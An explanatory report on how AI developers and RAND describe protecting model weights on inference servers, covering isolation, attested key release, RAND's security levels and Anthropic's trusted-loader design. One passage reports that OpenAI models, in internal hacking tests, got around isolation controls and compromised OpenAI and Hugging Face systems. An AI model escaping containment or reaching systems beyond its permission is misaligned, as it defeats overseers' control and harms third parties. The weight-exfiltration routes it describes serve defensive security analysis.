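# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND describe the security of AI inference systems

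## How a served model exposes its weights, and the terms needed to compare defences

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and the security of AI inference systems is the protection of the computers on which a developer does this for its users. When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a question, the answer comes from servers in a data centre that hold a working copy of the model, and a thief who copies the model off those servers can run it elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop those three products, have all published material on how they protect their models from theft. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) what it would take to stop thieves with different levels of capability.

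### What a thief would take

A trained model consists mostly of parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the numerical components, such as weights and biases, that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Security writers usually call all of them weights, as RAND does. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on the design of protected serving systems. For example, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion. At one byte per parameter, that model would take up about 1.6 terabytes and fit on a single commercial disk.

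Creating a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Those figures are from 2024, but the gap explains why a thief would target the weights. To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they may be able to infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits would not apply to the stolen copy. RAND knew of one top-ranking model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked irreversibly.

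The weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not a terabyte of weights. And as RAND pointed out, most people can use a model without ever reading its weights.

### Why inference needs readable weights, and many copies of them

Encryption can protect a model's weights on a disk or on their way across a network, but not while the model is running. To produce each token, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, which requires their decrypted values. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, would avoid the problem in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the available ways of protecting a running language model and concluded that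 hardware-isolated execution, described below, is the only practical one at present. That method also decrypts the weights, but it restricts who can see them afterwards.

While a service is running, decrypted weights ("readable weights" from here on) sit in the memory of its accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic. A weight-holding node is a server that has readable weights on it. On an ordinary node, the weights are also unencrypted in main memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The operating system or a person with physical access to the machine can read them there.

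A public service needs many such nodes. RAND assumed that commercial models are constantly available online, and one copy can answer only a limited number of users at once. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, therefore treat the number of copies as determined by the number of queries per second. For DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reported that a single unit for generating answers spanned 18 servers, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* put the output of one server at about 14,800 tokens per second. At that rate, a service writing a million tokens per second would need about 68 servers just to generate answers. Each server would hold readable weights in memory, and administrators and repair staff would have legitimate reasons to access it.

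A large model may be split across several servers, so an intruder who breaks into one may get only part of the weights. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, or roughly 810 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs that each load about 50 gigabytes. If those GPUs sit in two servers of eight, each server holds half the model. If the model were smaller or the GPUs had more memory, one server could hold all of it.

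### One request, from arrival to reply

The developers' serving software is mostly proprietary, but vLLM shows the basic process. Before any request arrives, each node that holds weights fetches them from storage and loads them. In a well-protected system, the stored files are encrypted, so the node must also obtain a key. A request then passes through four stages.

1. The API server receives the request over the network and converts the text into tokens. It holds no readable weights.
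2. The scheduler queues requests and chooses which ones the accelerators will process at each step. It holds no readable weights either.
3. On the weight-holding node, one worker process per accelerator runs the model. Readable weights are present here, and they stay in memory between requests.
4. The reply goes back through the API server, which streams it to the user as text. The reply contains no weights, but it leaves along a network path that begins at the weight-holding node.

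Large services split the work of running a model between groups of servers. Analytics Vidhya described DeepSeek's system as having one group that processes the prompt and another that writes the answer, each behind its own load balancer. Both groups run the model, so both hold readable weights.

Whether the internet-facing part of the system is safely separated from the weights depends on how the operator sets it up. The programs in this list can share a machine. In vLLM's own example of a small installation, the API server, the scheduler and four GPU workers all run on one server. An attacker who takes over the API server there, and then the operating system beneath it, has reached the weights. In larger installations, every API server connects to every scheduler, so that any of them can pass work to any copy of the model. This helps throughput, but it also gives an intruder on one API server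 a connection towards every copy.

### The four controls and the step of a theft that each one blocks

RAND analysed weight theft in three steps: reaching the weights, gaining access to them and exfiltrating them (moving them out of the system). Four kinds of control apply to those steps.

- Isolation separates weight-holding nodes from the internet, from other customers' workloads and from the rest of the company's network. It blocks the first step, in which an attacker moves from a hacked laptop or API server to a machine that holds weights.
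- Attested key release gives the decryption key only to a machine that has proved which software it is running. A thief who has copied the encrypted files, or who has started a doctored server, cannot turn the files into readable weights.
- Access control determines which people and programs may log in to the nodes or request the weights. It blocks the misuse of a stolen password, and of an employee's own legitimate account.
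- Egress control limits where data may go from the protected network, or how fast. It blocks the last step, and it is feasible because a model's replies are tiny compared with its weights.

A strong control in one place does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gave the example of an otherwise well-defended system with a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, which a thief could take instead. Distillation doesn't require access to any node that holds the weights. Someone trains an imitation of the model on its answers, which a paying customer can collect through ordinary use of the service. RAND listed distillation as an attack on weights, but the four controls above do little against it.

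### Trusted execution environments, attestation and keys

Much of the published material relies on a few terms from hardware security and cryptography.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's own operating system and operators cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the hardware switches off debugging features inside the area and can produce signed proof of the code running there. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE to protect it while it is in use. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, describes the model inside a TEE as operating on unencrypted weights. A program inside the TEE can therefore defeat the protection by leaking them.

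For AI, hardware isolation has to extend to the accelerator, a separate chip from the main processor. Sources differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as keeping them encrypted even there. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in GPU memory, the hardware restricts access to the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise describe data in the accelerator's private memory as unencrypted. In both accounts, the hardware keeps out an attacker who controls only the server's operating system, but the difference matters a good deal against someone who can probe the chip or subvert its firmware.

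Attestation is a signed report from a TEE's hardware on the software it has started. As the machine boots, the hardware computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each layer of software from the boot process up to the program itself. It then signs the list of hashes with a key built into the hardware. A remote party can compare these hashes with those of the version it has approved. A match shows that the approved program started on the machine, but someone still has to audit the code for flaws.

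A key management system (KMS) stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. A good one never releases its most important keys, but performs cryptographic operations with them on request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief therefore needs permission under the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of the key.

Systems of this kind usually combine a KMS with envelope encryption, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines as encrypting data with a data key and then encrypting that data key under another key. For a set of weights *W*, a data key *d* and a second key *k*, the operator computes:

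- encrypted weights = Encrypt(*d*, *W*)
- wrapped key = Encrypt(*k*, *d*)

The operator can store the encrypted weights and the wrapped key together, because neither can be decrypted without *k*, which stays inside the KMS. To load the model, a node sends the wrapped key to the KMS, gets *d* back if the policy allows it, and decrypts the weights locally. Changing *k* requires re-encrypting only the short key *d*, whereas a single-key system would have to re-encrypt a terabyte of weights. The last key in the chain has no other key to protect it, so AWS keeps its top-level keys in dedicated tamper-resistant hardware and never lets them leave it unencrypted.

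### RAND's attacker classes and Security Levels

A defence that would stop a lone criminal may fail against an intelligence agency, so any description of a defence must specify the attacker. RAND defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), each numbered to match the class it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints both sets of definitions.

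| Attacker class and level | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | What a system at this level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
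| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely thwart crime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies | Likely thwart most standard operations by such institutions |
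| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Plausibly thwart most such operations |

The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state can reuse the undisclosed software flaws and network of agents it already has, so $10 million buys much more for an OC4 attacker than for a newcomer. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 attacks a year.

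RAND's benchmark for each level is the minimum set of measures that RAND, after interviewing security experts, thought such a system would need. The levels are cumulative, so a developer that has adopted one SL4 measure has not reached SL4. The benchmarks also cover five settings in which weights need protection, including the public service and the research environment. A claim about serving machines therefore does not show how well the company protects the same weights elsewhere.

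RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance standard, and they are least certain at the highest levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses the same levels, but this is weak evidence of independent agreement because Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), also co-wrote the RAND report. In RAND's 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original scale "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) to distinguish it from a second scale for research ideas.

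## What the developers and RAND have published, and how firm each statement is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published security statements ranging from engineering posts to policies written for regulators. Few of these statements deal specifically with the machines that serve users. To compare a developer's security with RAND's levels, a reader has to know which machines a statement covers, whether the controls it describes exist yet, and which attackers the developer had in mind.

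### The documents

OpenAI has published the most. Its blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) makes six proposals for protecting AI data centres. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) followed a month later and covers the supercomputers on which the company trains its models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it rates High or, for the gravest new risks, Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises OpenAI's practices to meet Californian and EU requirements. On publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, so the newer policy does not replace the older one.

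In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's writing on security turned to a different danger, its own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal tests of hacking ability, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's stricter research environments, and *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the safeguards around Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is a general account running from training to deployment. Its headings cover containing models, monitoring them and preventing misuse, but not the theft of weights. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is therefore the most recent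 of these documents to list protections for weights.

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 is the stricter of the two now in use. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first model under ASL-3. A month later, Anthropic published a post on confidential inference, along with the paper it wrote with Pattern Labs. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) contains a newer list of controls. Anthropic expected to publish such a report every three to six months and issued another in August 2026, so the February wording may be out of date.

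Google DeepMind has kept to a single policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in its fourth edition. That edition, version 3.1, is dated 17 April. RAND followed its 2024 report on model weights with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for facilities that would run models while under attack from the most capable states.

| Date | Document | Subject | Claim status | Attackers |
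|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, infrastructure post | Serving and research | Recommended or under research | "Sophisticated" actors with strategic aims; corrupted data-centre staff |
| 2024 | RAND, report on model weights | Every setting, including public services | Recommended | Five classes, OC1 to OC5 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, research post | Research clusters | Mostly implemented | No class given; hijacked employee accounts and unauthorised staff access |
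| April 2025 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Whole company | Committed to, for models rated High | "External and internal adversaries", ungraded |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, ASL-3 report | Whole company | Implemented, partly in preliminary form | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks |
| June 2025 | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, confidential inference | Serving | Under research | Graded on RAND's levels |
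| February 2026 (later edition August 2026) | Anthropic, *Risk Report* | Whole company | Implemented | Most non-state attackers; unsophisticated insiders |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Whole company | Security levels recommended, with exceptions | Varies with the model; insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at "2+" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Whole company | Implemented | No class given |
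| August 2026 | RAND, inference facilities | Serving | Recommended | The most advanced states |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, post on pacing | Research clusters | Partly implemented | Mainly the models themselves |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra post | Development and release of one model | Implemented | Malicious users and the model itself |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, post on managing risk | Training to deployment | Implemented, for safeguards on model behaviour | Misuse and misaligned models |

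Two of the entries are entirely about serving: the confidential inference work, which is research, and RAND's design for secure facilities, which is a recommendation. The developers describe controls already in use only for research clusters or for the company as a whole. Anthropic's company-wide controls presumably protect its serving machines too, because the company says it is protecting the weights and those machines hold them. But readers have to infer how each control works on a server that is answering users.

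### Reading claim status from the wording

The main verb of a sentence usually settles whether a control exists.

| Claim status | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | "have implemented", "we use" | Anthropic on limiting the flow of data out of environments that hold weights |
| Committed to | "will require" | OpenAI on security practices for models rated High |
| Under research | "early", "nascent", "exploring" | Anthropic on confidential inference; OpenAI on confidential computing for GPUs |
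| Recommended to others | "should", "call for" | OpenAI on governments requiring companies that run models to secure their systems |

A single passage can contain statements of differing firmness. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that it had implemented "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. It expected the limits, over time, to become low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Only the first statement describes the system as it stood in May 2025. Summarising the passage as "Anthropic's bandwidth limits prevent theft" would present an expectation as a fact. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic still claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

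The word "may" is harder to interpret. OpenAI introduced its 2024 list of protections for research weights with "These measures may include", then described each one in the present tense, as a control it was already using. This probably means that the controls existed, but that OpenAI was not committing to apply all of them everywhere or to keep them. In the same post, OpenAI said that research sometimes made exceptions necessary, with other controls to compensate. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also mixes "may" with firmer wording. OpenAI writes there that access to model parameters through internal interfaces "is rate limited and subject to monitoring", while the granting of that access "may be monitored and logged".

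Conversely, "must" can make a goal look like a rule already in force. In its May 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that model weights must not be accessible to unauthorised cloud engineers or data-centre technicians. This is a goal, because it belongs to a list of six measures that OpenAI said would take research, investment and commitment to attain. OpenAI also wrote in the post that it defends against sophisticated attackers every day. That is a claim about the present, but OpenAI did not say that it was using the six measures to do so.

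Some security measures were only partly in place when OpenAI described them. In August 2026 it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for its research clusters. It required the strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra, and a significant number of those workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. The requirement was in force, but the machines that met it were still being built, so the status varied by workload. OpenAI was less specific in an earlier notice about Astra, from 7 August, saying only that it was "implementing stricter security controls".

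Other statements don't describe any control specifically enough to assign it a status. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in protecting its research infrastructure and weights, which is evidence only of spending. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* lists strategies such as advanced access controls and "cryptographic protections" but doesn't specify which systems they apply to.

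A developer's claim about a control is easier to trust when its documents show the control moving from plan to practice, as Anthropic's do for its rule that a second person must approve access to weights. Anthropic published "non-binding" plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, which remain on the page recording its safety policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). They included approval by more than one person, a hardware security key and access that expires. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had implemented a system with those features, and it still listed the rule in February 2026. The plans alone are weaker evidence, because Anthropic said that many of the planned measures were already in place without saying which, and it wrote most entries as instructions ("Implement multi-party authorization") that could describe either existing or future controls.

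Even when developers write that they "have implemented" a control, it may not apply completely. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so some ways around the controls existed when it declared ASL-3 active. This is a normal admission for a large company.

### What OpenAI's two frameworks promise

The *Preparedness Framework* is the closest OpenAI has come to a public promise about the security of weights. When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI says it "will require" practices including layered defences, tightly limited access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. The requirement applies during development as well as after release. OpenAI says it first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so these practices should have been in force since then at the latest.

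The promise is less firm than the verb suggests, because the practices appear in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that OpenAI warns is not a definitive list of what it will apply. Most are general security principles, such as giving staff only the access they need, and none is specific to the machines that serve models. OpenAI says only that it "may" require additional approvals for access to a model. The AI Lab Watch newsletter, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". That seems right based on the text alone, since a company could follow every one of the practices and land at SL2 or SL4, depending on how thoroughly it did so.

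The wording is stricter at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra tested this commitment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

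OpenAI says those safeguards address two routes to harm: malicious people using Astra, and Astra acting without authorisation. A thief who had copied the weights would fall under the first, but the main protections OpenAI describes against misuse are trained refusals, automated classifiers and account monitoring. Only the refusals would come with a stolen copy, and a thief could try to train them away. The stronger isolation of research clusters probably makes theft harder. Neither the August nor the September post sets out a Critical standard for protecting weights from theft, though OpenAI may have one internally. In August OpenAI said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, so the published commitments are likely to change.

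The *Frontier Governance Framework* is less detailed but firmer, because it describes current practice and doesn't require a capability threshold to be reached first. In it, OpenAI says it protects its "unreleased model weights" with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, including approval by several people.

The word "unreleased" could mean weights that OpenAI has not published for download, which would include those behind ChatGPT, or the weights of models not yet launched. The first reading fits a document written for regulators, who care about theft from any machine. But OpenAI used the same phrase in June 2024 about models in its research environment, which supports the second reading. On that reading, the list would leave out the serving machines. The framework doesn't define the term, so a customer or regulator who needs to know would have to ask OpenAI.

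### Which attackers each body sets out to stop

Anthropic has drawn its boundary most precisely. Under the ASL-3 security standard, as reproduced in the May 2025 report, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. It counts politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams as in scope, along with state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes:

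- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack methods or by recruiting an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state.

Anthropic classes insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. Engineers who maintain inference nodes that hold weights are therefore sophisticated insiders and outside the scope of ASL-3. The approval rule would still hinder them, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

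Anthropic widened this exclusion shortly before it activated ASL-3. Until 14 May 2025, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision to a footnote, but it is significant for assessing the security of serving machines because Anthropic no longer had to show that it could resist the people with the easiest access to the weights.

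Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest attackers has also changed. The 2025 standard excluded them because testing should confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. By February 2026, Anthropic said instead that defending against sophisticated insiders and capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This newer reason concerns how much protection the company can provide rather than how much a model needs. It is the more candid of the two, and the only one that would still hold if a future model were useful to a state.

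The same report is slightly inconsistent about state attackers. One appendix excludes only state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, so untargeted ones remain in scope, as in 2025. Another describes ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, and doesn't mention untargeted state attacks. It is safer to rely on the second, narrower description.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite the shared number. Both cover crime syndicates and industrial spies, but RAND also expects an SL3 system to be likely to thwart an insider with significant access. ASL-3 as published leaves such insiders out, so it falls short of SL3 in that respect.

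Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous model capability, using levels borrowed from RAND. Earlier editions recommended SL2 for models that could be misused for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", defined as SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND puts such attackers in its third class, so SL2+ is meant to address part of the SL3 threat without adopting SL3. Google DeepMind's examples of these measures include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response and exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups.

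| Capability the model has reached | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helps less-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Adds severely to the harm from cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence could limit the damage |
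| Manipulates people at scale | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can adapt |
| Substantially speeds up AI development | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models |
| Fully automates a team of AI researchers | 4 | A thief could reach far greater capabilities in a short time |

Google DeepMind's argument about weapons matches the level of security to the people who would benefit most from using the model, but a different, capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them. Google DeepMind itself lists a leak among the events that could be highly damaging. The company is more direct about cyberattacks, accepting that well-resourced states might be interested but concluding that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much.

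The "+" in level 2+ also adds few of the controls that a serving system needs most. Google DeepMind's examples for level 3 include measures to prevent one person from acting alone and to stop data from leaving, and measures to isolate model weights appear at level 4. The company may well have such controls already, since it says its security often exceeds its recommendations, but it does not commit to them at level 2+.

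Google DeepMind's recommendation allows exceptions. The company will accept the risk of a model if its weights have the recommended level of security, or if it "otherwise" judges their security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If the whole industry had weak security, that comparison could justify weak security at Google too. The company can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The text is therefore weaker than a member of the research organisation GovAI suggested in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which welcomed the change and described it as committing the company to a higher standard. The GovAI author noted separately that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, and the company would use that judgment when applying these exceptions.

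OpenAI has not graded attackers by capability. Its strongest language is in a May 2024 post calling for new measures, where it wrote of "determined and deeply embedded threats" and of adversaries who corrupt data-centre staff. The *Preparedness Framework* divides attackers only into external and internal, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers insider threats without specifying how capable an insider OpenAI expects to stop. OpenAI has published no target against which to measure its defences, so we can't conclude that they are weaker than Anthropic's.

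None of the three developers claims in these documents that its systems would defeat a determined operation by a leading state. Only RAND describes a serving facility designed to do so. RAND says developers could build one today with proven technology, but recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use, because of restrictions such as limited connectivity.

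### Shared terms and shared authors

The same ideas and phrases recur often across these documents. Much of the shared language has a common origin, so the repetition doesn't show that several expert bodies reached the same conclusion independently.

The clearest overlap between these sources is Dan Lahav, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and is chief executive of Irregular, the company that wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic. Irregular has a page with the same title as the report, which presents the report's 38 methods of attack and five security levels as a framework for security teams at AI companies. Irregular is therefore promoting a scale that its chief executive helped to design.

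Google DeepMind adopts the levels differently, explaining in a footnote that it follows RAND's security goals but not its benchmark measures. This is defensible, given RAND's own caveat about using those measures as a standard. But it means "Security Level 3" at Google need not involve the measures RAND associated with SL3, so two companies could both announce that level and have few controls in common.

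The developers also draw on one another and on their regulators. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track were influenced by Meta's framework. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters". The wording is too unusual for the two companies to have chosen it independently. It most likely comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy, so both companies may list the measure because they read the same rules.

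Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from separate work, such as two teams attacking different serving systems and finding that the same control stopped them. Until developers publish such results, the differences between their documents are more informative than the shared terms. For example, Anthropic's unusual definition of an insider shows that its standard does not cover one group of people, which agreement about Security Levels would not have shown.

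## Isolating the machines that hold readable weights

To judge a claim that the machines holding readable weights are isolated, a reader needs to know which machines those are, what other code runs on them, and what boundary separates them from the rest of the system. If a developer describes only the boundary, it could be a strong one around thousands of machines that also run a lot of other software, which might let an intruder in.

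Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, usually share one operating-system kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. Virtual machines each have their own operating system, and a hypervisor keeps them apart on the shared hardware. This isolation is stronger, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic list hypervisor flaws that let an attacker break out of one virtual machine into the host or a neighbouring one. A TEE is meant to protect its contents even from an attacker who controls the hypervisor. A separate server on its own network shares no hardware with other programs, so an attacker has to get in through its network connections or through physical access.

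### Anthropic's trusted loader

Engineers change serving software often, so if all of it could read the weights, a developer would have to trust all of it and check it again after every change. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the post that accompanied the paper with Pattern Labs, outlines a design that avoids this. One small program, the trusted loader, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader runs on its own virtual machine, and most of the serving software runs outside that machine, on what Anthropic calls the "untrusted" side.

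Once the loader has decrypted the weights and put them on the accelerator, a request takes the following path.

1. The request arrives encrypted. The API server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens, carries out most of the other processing that a request needs, and encrypts the result again.
2. The untrusted inference server receives the encrypted tokens. It can send work to the loader but cannot decrypt what it sends.
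3. The trusted loader decrypts the tokens, sends them to the accelerator and tells it which calculations to run.
4. The accelerator runs the model and returns the output to the loader, which encrypts it before it leaves the virtual machine.
5. The encrypted output travels back through the inference server to the API server, which sends the reply to the user.

| Part of the system | User's text | Weights |
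|---|---|---|
| API server | Readable | Absent |
| Untrusted inference server | Encrypted | Encrypted, if present |
| Trusted loader | Readable | Readable |
| Accelerator | Readable | Readable |
| Compute provider's hypervisor | Could read it in the loader's memory | Could read them in the loader's memory |

Someone who hacked the API server would get users' prompts but no weights. An intruder on the inference server could read neither the prompts nor the weights, but could still send requests to the loader.

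The inference server uses the loader as if it were an accelerator. Anthropic calls the loader a "virtual accelerator" because it accepts programs and runs them without needing any information about the model's architecture. Keeping the loader general also keeps the architecture out of its code, which isn't secret and which anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise against putting any of the model owner's secrets in the loader. The architecture instead arrives encrypted, along with the weights. One loader can then serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes it easier to audit.

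An attacker could ask a general loader to run a program that copies the weights to its output. Anthropic's loader therefore accepts only programs signed by the company's continuous integration server, which builds and tests its code. The signature certifies that several engineers have reviewed the program. But this means security also depends on the reviewers and the signing server, because a thief who got a malicious program signed could copy the weights without breaking into the loader's virtual machine.

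Reviewing such programs may also be harder than it sounds. RAND pointed out that code that outputs a single weight can be run repeatedly until it has output them all. An engineer could also extract the weights using code that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) and returns the result. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a program would reveal over millions of calls.

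#### What Anthropic leaves to its compute providers

Anthropic wants the loader to run in a full trusted execution environment (TEE). In its 2025 post, Anthropic said that widely supported technology could already disable debugging and prove which code was running, but that the features for sharing encrypted memory between a server and an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

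Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their paper that the attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the server it runs on. Anthropic's interim design has a large gap by that standard, because a corrupt administrator at the provider, or a hacker with a hypervisor flaw, might be able to read the loader's memory. The design would still protect the weights from someone who had taken over only the inference server, which is probably the more common attack.

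The remaining risk depends on the provider. An administrator who can't log in to a virtual machine may still be able to duplicate or reconfigure it through the provider's management interfaces, which the paper calls the control plane. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon designed its Nitro system to prevent any access by its own operators, wrote that guarantee into its service terms and had an outside firm check it. Anthropic's post doesn't name the providers the company would rely on or the guarantees it would want from them, so it's unclear whether the loader would have similar protection.

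Anthropic was "working on a system based on this design", but said it was too soon to predict the outcome of the research, so the post is not evidence of how the servers behind Claude are isolated. Anthropic also suggested adding functions to the loader later, such as limiting outgoing bandwidth or requiring a safety classifier to approve each request. Both could be useful, but they would make the loader larger and so harder to audit.

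### Two ways to bring the accelerator inside the boundary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of extending a TEE's protection from the main processor to the accelerator.

With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them into its private memory, encrypts its output, and turns off debugging and performance counters while it works. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has features of this kind. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the server around it passes along data that it can't read. In the looser version, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights first, then encrypts them again for the accelerator. This version needs two TEEs, and a flaw in either could expose the weights.

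Native support is weak because it depends on the chip's manufacturer. A flaw in the accelerator's hardware, firmware or driver could let the main processor read protected memory, turn debugging back on, or load a second program that reads the first one's data. RAND also noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks. Some accelerators also lacked full support for confidential computing, which is partly why Anthropic explored the separate loader. Anthropic urged chip designers to add that support.

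The alternative is to bridge the accelerator to a TEE on the main processor, which works with accelerators that have no TEE. One method uses processor or hypervisor features to ensure that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for this purpose. Another treats an entire virtual machine as the TEE and attaches the accelerator to it.

With bridging, the weights cross from the main processor to the accelerator unencrypted, which native support avoids. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" and warn of side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret data from signals such as timing or power use. The accelerator also needs its own protections, including memory encryption and disabled debugging. Using a whole virtual machine as the TEE is simpler, but it puts the operating system and all its services inside the TEE, where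 a bug in any of them could expose the weights.

Anthropic's design most resembles the version of bridging that uses a whole virtual machine. But the loader's memory is not encrypted, so its virtual machine lacks one of the main protections of a TEE. As the paper describes them, neither approach covers a model split across several accelerators, because the connections between accelerators are outside the paper's scope.

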